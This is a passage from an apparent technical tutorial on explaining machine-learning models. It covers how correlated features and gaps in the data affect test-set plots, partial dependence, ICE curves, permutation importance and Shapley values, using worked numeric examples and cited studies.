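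Janzing and colleagues consider an extreme case in which two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and the model uses only one of them. No test set, however large, can show which feature the model uses, because the two never differ. Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data split the credit equally between the two features. Shapley values that break the correlations give the unused feature no credit, but calculating them requires running the model on combinations that never occur in the data.

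### Why full logs rule out hidden confounders

Anyone studying real outcomes always has to worry about causes that nobody recorded. For example, two houses with the same floor area but different numbers of bedrooms may sell for different prices because one has a better view. Someone studying the model's response doesn't have this problem if the log contains every input.

The program computes its prediction only from its inputs. Janzing and colleagues draw this as a diagram in which a hidden common cause, say the age of the neighbourhood, influences several inputs, and the inputs determine the output. The hidden cause can make x1 and x2 rise together, but it can affect the prediction only through the inputs. If two cases have the same inputs except for x1, any difference between their predictions must come from x1. The analyst doesn't need to measure the hidden cause or even know that it exists.

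This argument fails if the log omits an input that the model uses and that varies with x1. If the log for model D contains x1 and the predictions but not x2, the analyst sees only the slope of +0.4 and cannot recover the −0.5. Recording some of the other inputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model predicts x2 + x3, where x3 equals 0.5·x1 plus independent noise, and the log omits x3. A regression of the predictions on x1 and x2 would then give x1 a coefficient of 0.5, although the model ignores x1. Auditors of commercial risk scores often have this problem because they have only some of the features.

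A log can also be incomplete even when it seems to include every feature. It may record age in ten-year bands while the model receives the exact age, or show a blank where the software filled in an average before running the model. If the developers replaced the model halfway through the period, the model version is effectively another input, and it can vary with x1 if the mix of applicants changed at the same time. Two rows with identical entries but different predictions show that something is missing from the log or that the model's output is partly random. Finding no such pair is weak evidence that the log is complete, because few rows are identical in most datasets with many features.

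## When the test set lacks the values or combinations in question

A complete log lets an analyst separate the effects of correlated features only where it contains cases to compare. In the running example, about 95% of houses with a floor area of x2 = 1.3 have a bedroom entry x1 between 0.3 and 2.0. The test set can show how predictions for these houses change as x1 varies within that range. About one house in six overall has an x1 of −1 or less, but almost none of those have this floor area, so the test set shows practically nothing about the prediction for that combination.

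### Three kinds of gap

A test-set plot ends at the largest observed value of x1, which is typically about 3.4 among 2,000 test cases. Anyone who extends the average curve to x1 = 5 is guessing, and the model's predictions there may be quite different.

**Sparse stretches inside the range.** Suppose a town has many flats under 120 square metres, a few villas over 300, and nothing in between. Plotting software usually joins neighbouring points with a line, so the curve crosses the empty stretch as if there were homes of those sizes. Kronseder, in *PDP and Correlated Features*, warns that such a line may be inappropriate between widely spaced values and that a single outlier can change it a lot.

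A test set can lack a combination of values even when each value is common. Kronseder constructs a function that predicts a potato's size from the amounts of soil and water. It adds the two amounts, but returns zero if one is far too large for the other. Farmers who use more soil also use more water, so none of the 100 observations has a predicted size of zero. Anyone who saw only those observations would conclude that the function just adds.

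A histogram of x1 shows where the range ends and where cases are sparse, but it can't show missing combinations because it leaves out the other features. A test-set plot has the same weakness. The plot may have hundreds of dots near x1 = −1, but a house with x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.3 would be about five standard deviations larger than the average house with that number of bedrooms.

### Two models that agree on the test set

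Compare these two models:

f = x2

g = x2 + 5·max(0, |x1 − x2| − 2)

The first is model B from the earlier sections. The second makes the same prediction unless x1 and x2 differ by more than 2, and beyond that point it adds 5 for every further unit of difference. For a house with x2 = 1.3, the predictions are:

| x1 entry | Prediction of f | Prediction of g |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
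| −1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| −2 | 1.3 | 7.8 |

In the data, x1 − x2 has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2·0.9 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.447. A difference of 2 is almost 4.5 standard deviations, and x1 and x2 differ by more than that in about 8 in a million cases. A test set of 10,000 rows has a 93% chance of containing no such case. The extra term raises the mean squared error by only about 0.000003.

Now suppose the analyst pairs each x1 with the x2 of a randomly chosen case. The variance of x1 − x2 becomes 2, and the two models' predictions differ on about 16% of rows. The average squared difference is 2.8, almost a million times as large as in the real data. To compute partial dependence, which the next section explains, the analyst runs the model on rows recombined in this way.

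An analyst can't tell from the test set which model they have, because everything calculated from it depends only on the predictions for its rows. If two functions give the same predictions on those rows, they have the same accuracy, calibration and test-set plot. Matching cases or regressing the predictions on the features won't distinguish them either. With more data, the analyst would need nearly 400,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one where f and g differ, and the difference would average only about 0.5. Someone who can run the model could distinguish them with a single query at x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.3, but they would have to think of trying those values.

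### How models fill gaps

*Extrapolation* means predicting for a feature combination outside the support of the training data. The prediction depends on how that type of model extends the patterns it fitted elsewhere.

A regression tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts one constant in each, usually the average outcome of the training cases there. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) explains that cases beyond a feature's range in the training data all fall into the outermost box, so the prediction stays at its value for the edge of the data. The same happens in random forests and in gradient boosting, which adds up many trees. Where data are sparse, a tree jumps from one constant to another at a point that the data barely determine. For a missing combination, the order of the splits can matter. If a tree puts all houses with few bedrooms (x1 below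 −0.5) into one box and never divides it by floor area, a spacious house in that box gets the average price of mostly small houses.

Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, point out that a tree with a constant prediction in each leaf cannot predict outside the range of outcomes in its training data. A tree trained on houses that sold for up to $900,000 never predicts $1 million, whatever the floor area. Some trees avoid this by fitting a straight line in each leaf, but Andonovikj and colleagues note that these can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, particularly from leaves with few cases.

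A linear model extends every slope indefinitely and adds the features' contributions for any combination of values. This works well if the true relationship is linear everywhere, although predictions still become less precise away from the data. In a regression fitted to 2,000 cases from the running example, with noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of the estimated average outcome is about 0.05 at x1 = 2 and x2 = 2. It is about 0.20 at x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, because few cases help to separate the two slopes. The larger standard error is still calculated on the assumption that the relationship stays linear, so it does not account for a bend in the gap in the data.

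Many neural networks are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which return zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. The output of a ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces joined at bends. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with twelve ReLUs to reproduce the curve x². When they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the bends. Where training data are sparse, the network lacks this guidance and tends to fit long straight lines across the true curve.

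The outermost linear piece continues indefinitely beyond the data. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks approach a straight line in every direction from the origin, and can therefore extrapolate linear relationships but not most curved ones. The proof doesn't automatically cover smoother units. The network that Rocha and colleagues measured diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, flattens out on one side.

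The function g is itself a small ReLU network, because its extra term equals

5·max(0, x1 − x2 − 2) + 5·max(0, x2 − x1 − 2).

If no training case has a difference above 2, both units return zero throughout training. Changing the factor of 5 to 50 or 0 would then leave the training error the same, so ordinary fitting does not favour any of these values, though a penalty on large weights would shrink the factor. A model can therefore fit the data well and still behave like g, but this doesn't mean that training is likely to produce g.

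### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) study this problem in models that people actually train. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may still behave differently from one another outside that domain.

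In an experiment in the 2020 preprint, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. On the standard test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then used artificially corrupted images as *stress tests*, which check behaviour the ordinary test set doesn't cover. On pixelated images, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Ordinary test accuracy would have given almost no information about which of the 50 classifiers did best on pixelated images.

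The paper also uses a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so the early curves have the same shape. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and about 12% with the second. A forecaster with only the early counts could not choose between the pairs without outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

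Neither example measures the response to a single feature, but Li (2026) comes closer in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features, trained several types of model that all had low error, and compared their Shapley values. The true average size of the contribution from credit inquiries was 37.5, and the models' values ranged from 35.6 to 41.8. Two less important features, delinquencies and credit utilization, changed places in the ranking between models. Li attributes the differences to underspecification. But with independent features, few combinations are missing from 10,000 cases, so ordinary fitting errors could account for much of the disagreement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models with low error can have different explanations than that missing combinations cause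 the differences.

Other follow-ups suggest ways to handle the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a 2025 paper on medical imaging, treats variation between seeds as another source of uncertainty. In its simulations, this raised the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists three common stress tests: checking subgroups, testing on data from a different distribution, and modifying inputs to see whether the output changes inconsistently. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidates, which for f and g is a single well-chosen row.

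### A gap in the test set may not be a gap in training

Where a test-set plot is blank, the model may still have had training data. Suppose one application in 2,000 asks for a loan of more than $500,000, and a lender randomly assigns 8,000 applications to training and 2,000 to testing. The test set has about a 37% chance of containing no such loan, but the training set has only about a 2% chance. The test set can also contain amounts that the model never saw, as when a lender tests the model on later applications and the maximum loan has gone up since training.

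| | Covered in training | Missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered in the test set** | The plot shows predictions based on similar cases | The plot shows extrapolated predictions, and the outcomes show how accurate they are |
| **Missing from the test set** | The plot is blank, but the model had similar cases to learn from | The plot is blank, and the model extrapolates |

The analyst needs the test set to find out whether the plot contains evidence about a value, and the training inputs, but not their outcomes, to find out whether a prediction is an extrapolation. An outside auditor who has only a test set can use it in place of the training inputs if both sets are random samples of the same population, but will sometimes suspect a gap in the training data where there was none.

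### Checking for gaps

The quickest check is to count the cases in each bin of x1, which shows where the range ends and where cases are sparse. Equal-width bins work better here than quantile bins, which become wider where cases are rare.

Pairwise scatter plots can reveal missing combinations. The analyst plots x1 against every other feature and marks where the altered cases would lie. In the running example, a house with x1 = −2 and x2 = 1.3 is clearly outside the diagonal band. But pairwise plots can miss gaps that involve three features. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are each −1 or 1, and their product is always 1. Every pair of values occurs, so all the scatter plots look complete, yet four of the eight possible combinations never occur.

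**Distance to the nearest training cases** takes all the features into account. The analyst puts the features on a common scale and measures how far each training case is from its nearest neighbour. An altered row is suspicious if its distance to the nearest training case is greater than, say, 95% of those distances. In the running example, with 8,000 training cases, a typical case is about 0.01 from its nearest neighbour. The altered house is usually more than 1 away from every training case.

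This check becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows, because even real cases are then far from their neighbours. Suppose a case with 50 features is 7 units from its nearest neighbour, and both have the same x1. Changing x1 by 3 increases the distance only to √(49 + 9) ≈ 7.6, which may look unremarkable.

Kasahara and colleagues use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a row is from the average training case, taking the correlations between features into account. With two features of average 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, its square is

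D² = (x1² − 1.8·x1·x2 + x2²) / 0.19.

About 95% of cases have a D² below 6. The point x1 = 2, x2 = 2 has a D² of about 4, while x1 = 2, x2 = −2 has a D² of 80, although both are the same straight-line distance from the centre. A large value is a warning, but Kasahara and colleagues stress that a small one doesn't establish that a row is within the support. In the town with only flats and villas, a house of exactly average size has a distance of zero, yet it falls in the gap between the two groups, where there are no data.

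Andonovikj and colleagues build the same distance into a tree model. Each leaf predicts a constant near its own training cases. As the distance from those cases grows, the leaf gradually switches to a more flexible prediction that has its own estimate of uncertainty.

**Convex-hull membership** means that a row is a weighted average of training cases, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. On a scatter plot, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the dots. It includes any holes in the middle, so a row inside the hull may still be in a gap in the data.

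With many features the opposite problem is worse. Nearly every real case is outside the hull, so the check can't help to judge altered ones. For example, with 50 independent standard normal features and 10,000 training cases, a new case is typically about √50 ≈ 7 units from the centre. Measured along the line from the centre to the new case, the training cases follow a standard normal distribution, and the furthest of them reaches only about 4. The new case is beyond all of them in that direction, so it can't be an average of them. If the features are all yes-or-no, only an exact copy of a training case is inside the hull, because a row of zeros and ones is never a weighted average of different rows of zeros and ones.

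**A classifier can be used to check whether altered rows resemble real ones.** The analyst labels equal numbers of both, trains a classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. Each real row and its altered copy should stay in the same part, or the classifier can exploit their similarity. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the altered rows resemble real data. Otherwise, its output helps identify which altered rows are unrealistic. If it gives a row a probability p of being altered, p/(1 − p) estimates how many times as common such rows are in the altered data as in the real data. For recombined rows in the running example, the exact ratio at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 is about 3,500.

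The analyst needs a classifier that can use combinations of features, such as boosted trees. Recombining rows leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged, so a classifier that adds up a separate contribution from each feature can't beat chance, however many combinations are new.

Domain rules catch errors that statistical checks miss. Before running the model, a program can use them to reject rows such as the 20-year-old applicant with twenty years in the current job. Some impossible rows, such as a hospital record that lists a pregnancy for a patient without a uterus, differ from a real row in only one yes-or-no entry, so they may seem close to it by any measure of distance. But passing the rules shows only that someone thought the combination possible. The one-bedroom house of 200 square metres would pass, although it lies outside the support.

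### Ships that pass the distance check

Kasahara and colleagues show why a row that passes these checks can still get a doubtful prediction. They predicted cargo ships' annual fuel consumption from hourly tracking data. For dry bulk carriers, which transport unpackaged goods such as coal and iron ore, they had 2,443 ship-years, each covering one ship for one year. They trained on 2019 and 2020 and tested on 2021. The engineering formula behind the official emissions inventories overpredicted total fuel consumption in 2021 by 6.5%, while every model they estimated from data came within a few percent.

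The researchers then changed the recorded speeds at sea by between −20% and +10%, kept distances fixed, recalculated all inputs that depend on speed, and ran the models again. According to the engineering formula, engine power rises with the cube of speed. But slower ships take longer to cover the same distance, so the main engine's fuel consumption for the trip falls roughly with the square of speed, or by about 19% when speed falls by 10%. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost no change in consumption, and some even predicted lower consumption at higher speeds.

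Because many of these models used trees, extrapolation was an obvious possible cause of the flat response to the real data. To test this, the researchers replaced reported fuel consumption with the formula's own output and retrained the models. The linear models, which had that output among their inputs, recovered the correct response exactly. The tree-based models deviated near the edges of the speed range, gradient boosting most of all, but not enough to explain the flat response.

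The Mahalanobis distances also gave little sign of a gap. The researchers calculated the share of altered ship-years that were further from the observed data than 95% of the observed ship-years. For the inputs of the main machine-learning models, reducing speeds by 10% gave a share of 6%, and reducing them by 20% gave a share of 10%, compared with 5% for unaltered data. Measurement errors of plausible kinds and sizes didn't account for the flat response either, and it remains partly unexplained.

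The same check did show large gaps in other tests. When the researchers trained on the smaller three quarters of the ships and predicted the largest quarter, 45% of the held-out ship-years exceeded the distance threshold for the machine-learning inputs, but only 2% did for the inputs of the regressions based on the engineering formula. Whether the training data cover a case therefore depends on which inputs the model uses. Across such tests, however, the distances corresponded poorly to the errors of the tree-based models, so they are more useful as a warning than for predicting accuracy.

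Nobody observed the same voyages at the altered speeds, so the engineering formula is a benchmark rather than a known truth. One regression kept the formula's general shape but estimated its coefficients freely, and it too had a weaker response than the benchmark. When the researchers constrained it to be most efficient at the engine's design load, its response came much closer, but the data rejected that constraint. The disagreement matters for policy because it determines whether slowing down appears worthwhile. In an illustrative calculation, Kasahara and colleagues valued the changes in fuel, carbon emissions and sailing time from cutting speeds by 5% or 10%. Slowing down had a net benefit under the engineering formula and the constrained regression, but a net cost under the machine-learning models and the unconstrained regression. All of these except the engineering formula had predicted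 the 2021 total to within a few percent.

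## Changing the feature by hand

An analyst who can run the model can create the cases the test set lacks by changing x1 in real cases.

### One curve per case, and their average

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned this into a plot, the *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot. It has one curve per case:

1. Choose a list of values for x1, called the grid.
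2. Copy the case's row once for each grid value.
3. Replace x1 in each copy with a grid value and leave the other entries alone.
4. Run the model on the copies and join the predictions with a line.
5. Repeat for the other cases.

With two features, the curve for case i is

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, x2ᵢ),

where v is the grid value and x2ᵢ is the case's own x2. If the model has more features, x2ᵢ stands for all the other inputs. *Partial dependence* (PD), which Friedman had introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves:

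PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, x2ᵢ).

With 2,000 cases and 20 grid values, the analyst must compute 40,000 predictions but doesn't need the outcomes. Molnar and colleagues advise against an evenly spaced grid, although many programs use one by default. If a few houses have far more bedrooms than the rest, an evenly spaced grid contains many bedroom counts that no house has. Using quantiles or randomly drawn observed values as the grid avoids this.

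The table works through four houses for model D from the earlier sections, which predicts −0.5·x1 + x2.

| House | x1 | x2 | Prediction, unaltered | x1 set to 0 | x1 set to 1 | x1 set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.65 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.05 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
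| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The last three columns of each house's row are its ICE curve, and the bottom row gives the partial dependence. A test-set plot would show the unaltered predictions, which rise with x1 with a best-fit slope of 0.4. But model D's response to x1 is a fall of 0.5 per unit, which appears in every ICE curve and in their average.

### Why the cross effects disappear

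In a test-set plot, the houses on the right are larger than those on the left. In the PD calculation, the same four floor areas contribute to the average at every grid value, so floor area can't produce a slope. For a smooth model,

PD′(v) = E[ ∂f/∂x1 (v, X2) ].

The slope of the test-set curve had a second term, m′(x1) times the response to x2, because the average x2 changed along the horizontal axis. Changing x1 by hand leaves the average x2 the same, so the slope no longer includes that term.

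Another difference is that PD averages over all cases, including those whose other features rarely occur with v, whereas the own effect in the test-set curve is an average over only the cases that really have x1 = v. For example, setting x1 to 2 for house 1 produces a very small house with a great many bedrooms. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of predicting walking speed from height and weight. Computing PD at a height of two metres means assigning that height to everyone, including people who weigh less than 50 kg.

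If x1 is independent of the other features, the altered rows resemble real ones and PD is the model's average response to x1. If x1 is correlated with other features, PD still describes the model's function, but partly for combinations of feature values that were missing from its training data.

### Partial dependence for f and g

The previous section compared f = x2 with g, a model that makes the same predictions except where x1 and x2 differ by more than 2. These are g's ICE curves for the four houses:

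| House | x1 set to 0 | x1 set to 1 | x1 set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

All of f's curves are flat. House 1 accounts for more than 80% of the rise in g's average, and its altered row is the least realistic of the four.

The result is similar for the whole population. The average of f stays at 0 whatever x1 is. At x1 = 2, the extra term in g is 5·max(0, −x2) for practically every house. Since max(0, −x2) averages 0.40 when x2 is standard normal, g's PD there is about 2.0. At x1 = 0 the extra term averages only 0.08, so g's PD rises by about 1.9 from x1 = 0 to x1 = 2. Half of the altered rows at x1 = 2 have a negative x2 and contribute to this rise, but only about two in 100,000 real houses with x1 = 2 have a negative x2.

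Both models' test-set curves rise by 1.8 over the same range, which is close to 1.9 by coincidence. At x1 = −2, the test-set curves are at −1.8, while g's PD is back at 2.0.

Whether the rise of 1.9 is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. The function g does return those values, and someone who enters the wrong number of bedrooms for a small house could get one of them, but almost no correctly recorded house will.

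### Two programs, two curves

scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, warns that correlated features lead to "absurd data points". The library has two ways to compute PD. The "brute" method follows the definition above. The faster "recursion" method works only for some tree-based models, for which it is the default. It doesn't alter any rows. Instead it follows the tree downwards, and at each split on a feature other than x1 it takes both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way.

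According to the documentation, the two methods may disagree on unlikely combinations. The disagreement can be large. Suppose a tree splits first at x1 = 0 and then, on both sides, at x2 = 0. It predicts 0.8 if x2 is positive and −0.8 otherwise, so its response to x1 is zero. The brute method gives a PD of 0 everywhere. But in the running example, 86% of the houses with a positive x1 also have a positive x2. The recursion method uses these shares, so it brings back part of the cross effect and returns 0.57 for positive x1 and −0.57 for negative x1.

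### When opposite responses cancel

An average can also be flat because individual responses in opposite directions cancel out. In the model x1·x2 from an earlier section, each house's ICE curve is a straight line with slope x2, but PD is zero everywhere.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of one feature if a second feature is at least zero, and falls by 5 per unit otherwise. The two groups are equally large. They fitted boosted trees to these cases. In the PD curve, the first feature seemed hardly to matter, but the ICE curves formed two clear bundles, one rising and one falling.

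They found the same pattern in data from a depression trial with 156 patients, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the predicted depression score by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. If the trial assigned treatments at random, the altered rows are plausible, because each patient could just as well have received the other treatment.

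Curves that differ in shape show that the model contains an interaction, but the interaction may come from noise in the training data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns of this for clinical models and advises staying within the range of observed data. To check the depression result, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model without interactions between treatment and the other features, generated artificial outcomes from it 19 times, and refitted the original type of model each time. They then hid the real ICE plot among the 19 plots from the refitted models. If there were no real interaction, a viewer would have a one in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. They judged the real plot clearly identifiable. The same test on a neural network for wine quality gave only modest evidence of an interaction.

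ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A *centred* ICE plot subtracts from each curve its value at a common starting point, so only the changes remain. Colouring the curves by a second feature, such as marital status, can then show which cases respond in which direction.

### A random forest and an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues also used ICE curves to look at extrapolation. They simulated 1,000 cases with two features, x1 and x2, between −1 and 1 and left out every case in which both were positive. The outcome was 10·x1², plus 1 if x2 was at least zero, plus a little noise. They trained a random forest and marked each ICE curve with a dot at the case's real x1.

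The curves for cases with positive x2 had no dots to the right of zero, yet they rose there roughly in proportion to x1². In the forest's training data, positive x1 occurred only with negative x2, and the forest applied the pattern from those cases to cases with positive x2. This happens when trees split on x1 without also separating the cases by x2.

No data came from the empty quadrant, so a formula that behaved quite differently there would have produced the same training set and the same forest. The extrapolation looks sensible because it continues the formula that Goldstein and colleagues used. The dots show where the curve has support, but not whether it is right elsewhere. In the wine data, the predicted score of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose again as pH increased. There were no low-alcohol wines in the rising stretch, and Goldstein and colleagues attributed the rise to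 the trend among stronger wines.

### Ten features, two of them correlated

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, measured how much correlation distorts such results. They simulated an outcome from ten features:

- x1 to x5 each had a coefficient of 1.
- x6 had a coefficient of 0.
- x7 to x10 had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5.

Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases, trained random forests, neural networks and linear models, and repeated this 50 times. All features were uniform between 0 and 1 and independent, except for x1 and x2, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9.

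Their main measure was *permutation importance*, which is how much the existing model's error grows when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Like PD, this can combine a value of one feature with values of other features that would not realistically occur with it.

When the features were independent, all three types of model ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. The forests and networks also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models kept the correct order. In a variation with smaller coefficients for x1 and x2, larger samples removed the exaggerated importance of these two features when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

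The ICE curves had similar problems. Hooker and Mentch drew them for 11 fixed cases with typical feature combinations. With correlated features, the neural networks' curves differed considerably from the true straight lines. Each plotted curve was an average over the repetitions, so a single network's curves would have varied more.

### Why trees borrow distant neighbours

A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome was x1 plus noise, so x2 was irrelevant. The two features again had a correlation of 0.9, and each random forest learned from 200 cases. The forests' predictions depended almost only on x1 where there were data, but they also depended on x2 in the corners without data.

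The correct prediction for a row with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 is 0.9, but no training case is nearby, so each tree groups the row with cases from elsewhere. A tree that separated the cases by x1 groups it with cases where both features are high and predicts near 0.9, while a tree that separated them by x2 groups it with cases where both are low and predicts near 0.1. Random forests typically let each split choose from only a random subset of the features, so some splits have to use x2, which is a good substitute for x1 in these data. If half the trees predict near 0.9 and half near 0.1, the forest predicts about 0.5.

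If we lower x2 from 0.9 to 0.1 in a real case where x1 = 0.9, the prediction falls from about 0.9 to 0.5, although x2 has no influence on the outcome. PD and permutation importance use many rows altered this way.

Neural networks failed differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. Any one network's ICE curve could therefore rise or fall there without support from the data.

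Linear models avoid both problems because they extend every slope unchanged. Hooker and Mentch prove that every ICE curve of a least-squares model is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient, no matter how strongly the features are correlated. The same is therefore true of its PD. But extending the slopes into the empty corners was safe in these simulations because the linear models also had the right form.

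Hooker and Mentch compare the curves with the formula that generated the outcomes. The forest's curve for x2 doesn't match that formula, but it correctly describes the forest, which does return 0.5 for the altered row.

### What Hooker and Mentch recommend instead

To measure importance, they recommend two approaches, which can be combined:

- *Conditional permutation* replaces x1 with values that are plausible given the case's other features. The analyst first has to estimate which values are plausible.
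- *Retraining* fits a new model without x1, or with x1 shuffled, and compares its error with the original model's.

In the ten-feature simulation, these measures ranked the features in the same order. They also gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated, because either can partly replace the other. But the choice of method can matter in practice. For a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features, temperature seemed important under ordinary permutation and quite unimportant after retraining.

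Retraining without the feature shows how well a new model could do without it, but not how the existing model responds to it. If a bank refuses someone a loan, knowing how well the bank could have predicted defaults without salaries would do little to help them understand how their salary affected the decision.

Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the altered row is plausible, but they warn against averaging just the solid parts. That average can rise even when every curve is flat, as the curves for model f are in the running example. Suppose the analyst keeps a house's curve only where x1 is within two standard deviations of what is usual for its floor area. The curves that remain at x1 = 0 belong to houses of average size, and those that remain at x1 = 2 belong to large ones. Their average rises from 0 to about 1.7, which is nearly the same as in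 the test-set plot. Accumulated local effects, which the next section describes, avoid this problem by averaging changes instead of levels.

Another suggestion is to approximate the model's predictions with an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature, and to plot those curves. If the analyst fits the additive model only to real rows, it needs no artificial cases, but for the same reason it would give practically identical curves for f and g.

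### Which cases should the average include?

Much of the argument about artificial cases has taken place among researchers who work on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. To calculate them, a program needs an average prediction for a case when it knows only some of the features. With two features, the Shapley value of x1 is

φ1 = ½·[v(x1) − v(none)] + ½·[v(x1, x2) − v(x2)].

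Here v(none) is the average prediction over all cases, and v(x1, x2) is the actual prediction. The first bracket is the change when the program is given x1 first, and the second is the change when it is given x1 after x2.

The dispute is about how to compute v(x1) and v(x2). *Marginal* averaging keeps the case's x1 and draws x2 from all cases, so v(x1) is the partial dependence at x1. *Conditional* averaging draws x2 only from cases with that x1, so v(x1) is the height of the test-set curve. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two averages agree only when the features are independent.

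For model B, which predicts x2, take a house with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.8. Marginal averaging gives x1 a value of 0 and x2 a value of 1.8. Conditional averaging gives each of them 0.9.

Critics of marginal averaging argue that a model's outputs on impossible cases are unreliable and shouldn't influence the explanation. This objection is strong if the reader wants to learn about house prices or the predictions that real houses receive. It is weaker if the reader wants to know what the model does when an entry changes, because the model still produces those outputs, reliable or not. Molnar and colleagues accept extrapolation as the correct choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data. A lender worried about false salary entries has reason to study this sensitivity, because a false entry can create an impossible combination of values.

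Janzing and colleagues defend marginal averaging by arguing that changing one input is an intervention on the program that leaves the other inputs as they were, so the average should keep them unchanged too. This argument is sound for the response, but it doesn't show that the average is useful when much of it comes from impossible rows, as it does for g.

Their experiments don't settle this either. They used linear models and defined the correct contribution of a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. They report that marginal averaging came closer to this target over 1,000 runs on smartphone sensor data, and in simulations. But in choosing this target they already assumed that the response is what matters, and linear models are the ones for which Hooker and Mentch found no distortion.

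Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls conditional averaging fundamentally flawed. For two features, he shows that conditional values equal the average of two causal analyses, one in which x1 influences x2 and one in which x2 influences x1. At most one of these is correct, and neither is correct if a third factor drives both features. He treats extrapolation as a practical problem that better data or models can partly fix. His criticism applies to anyone who reads conditional values as causal effects, but not to someone who only wants to compare predictions between cases, since that involves no claim about causes.

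**Chen and colleagues** say the choice depends on the purpose, with marginal averaging being "true to the model" and conditional averaging "true to the data". They also trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the health records of 25,535 people. The model didn't use body mass index, and marginal averaging gave the index no credit, but conditional averaging gave it some because it varies with waist circumference and other features the model did use. That could help an auditor who suspects a model tracks a sensitive feature indirectly, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis would also reveal this.

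Their distinction is sensible, but the gene experiment had a third purpose, which was to find the genes that determine a drug response. Conditional averaging did better at this with a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Marginal averaging also recovered more of the right genes when the researchers used a model that spreads weight over each group. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. The result therefore depended on the model as well as the kind of average.

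Conditional Shapley values also don't exactly answer the question about comparisons. For model D, the conditional value of x1 is −0.05·x1 + 0.225·x2. Averaged over houses with the same x1, it rises by 0.15 per unit of x1, while the test-set curve rises by 0.4 and the response is −0.5. The Shapley value differs from both because it averages equally the test-set curve and a comparison in which x2 is already known.

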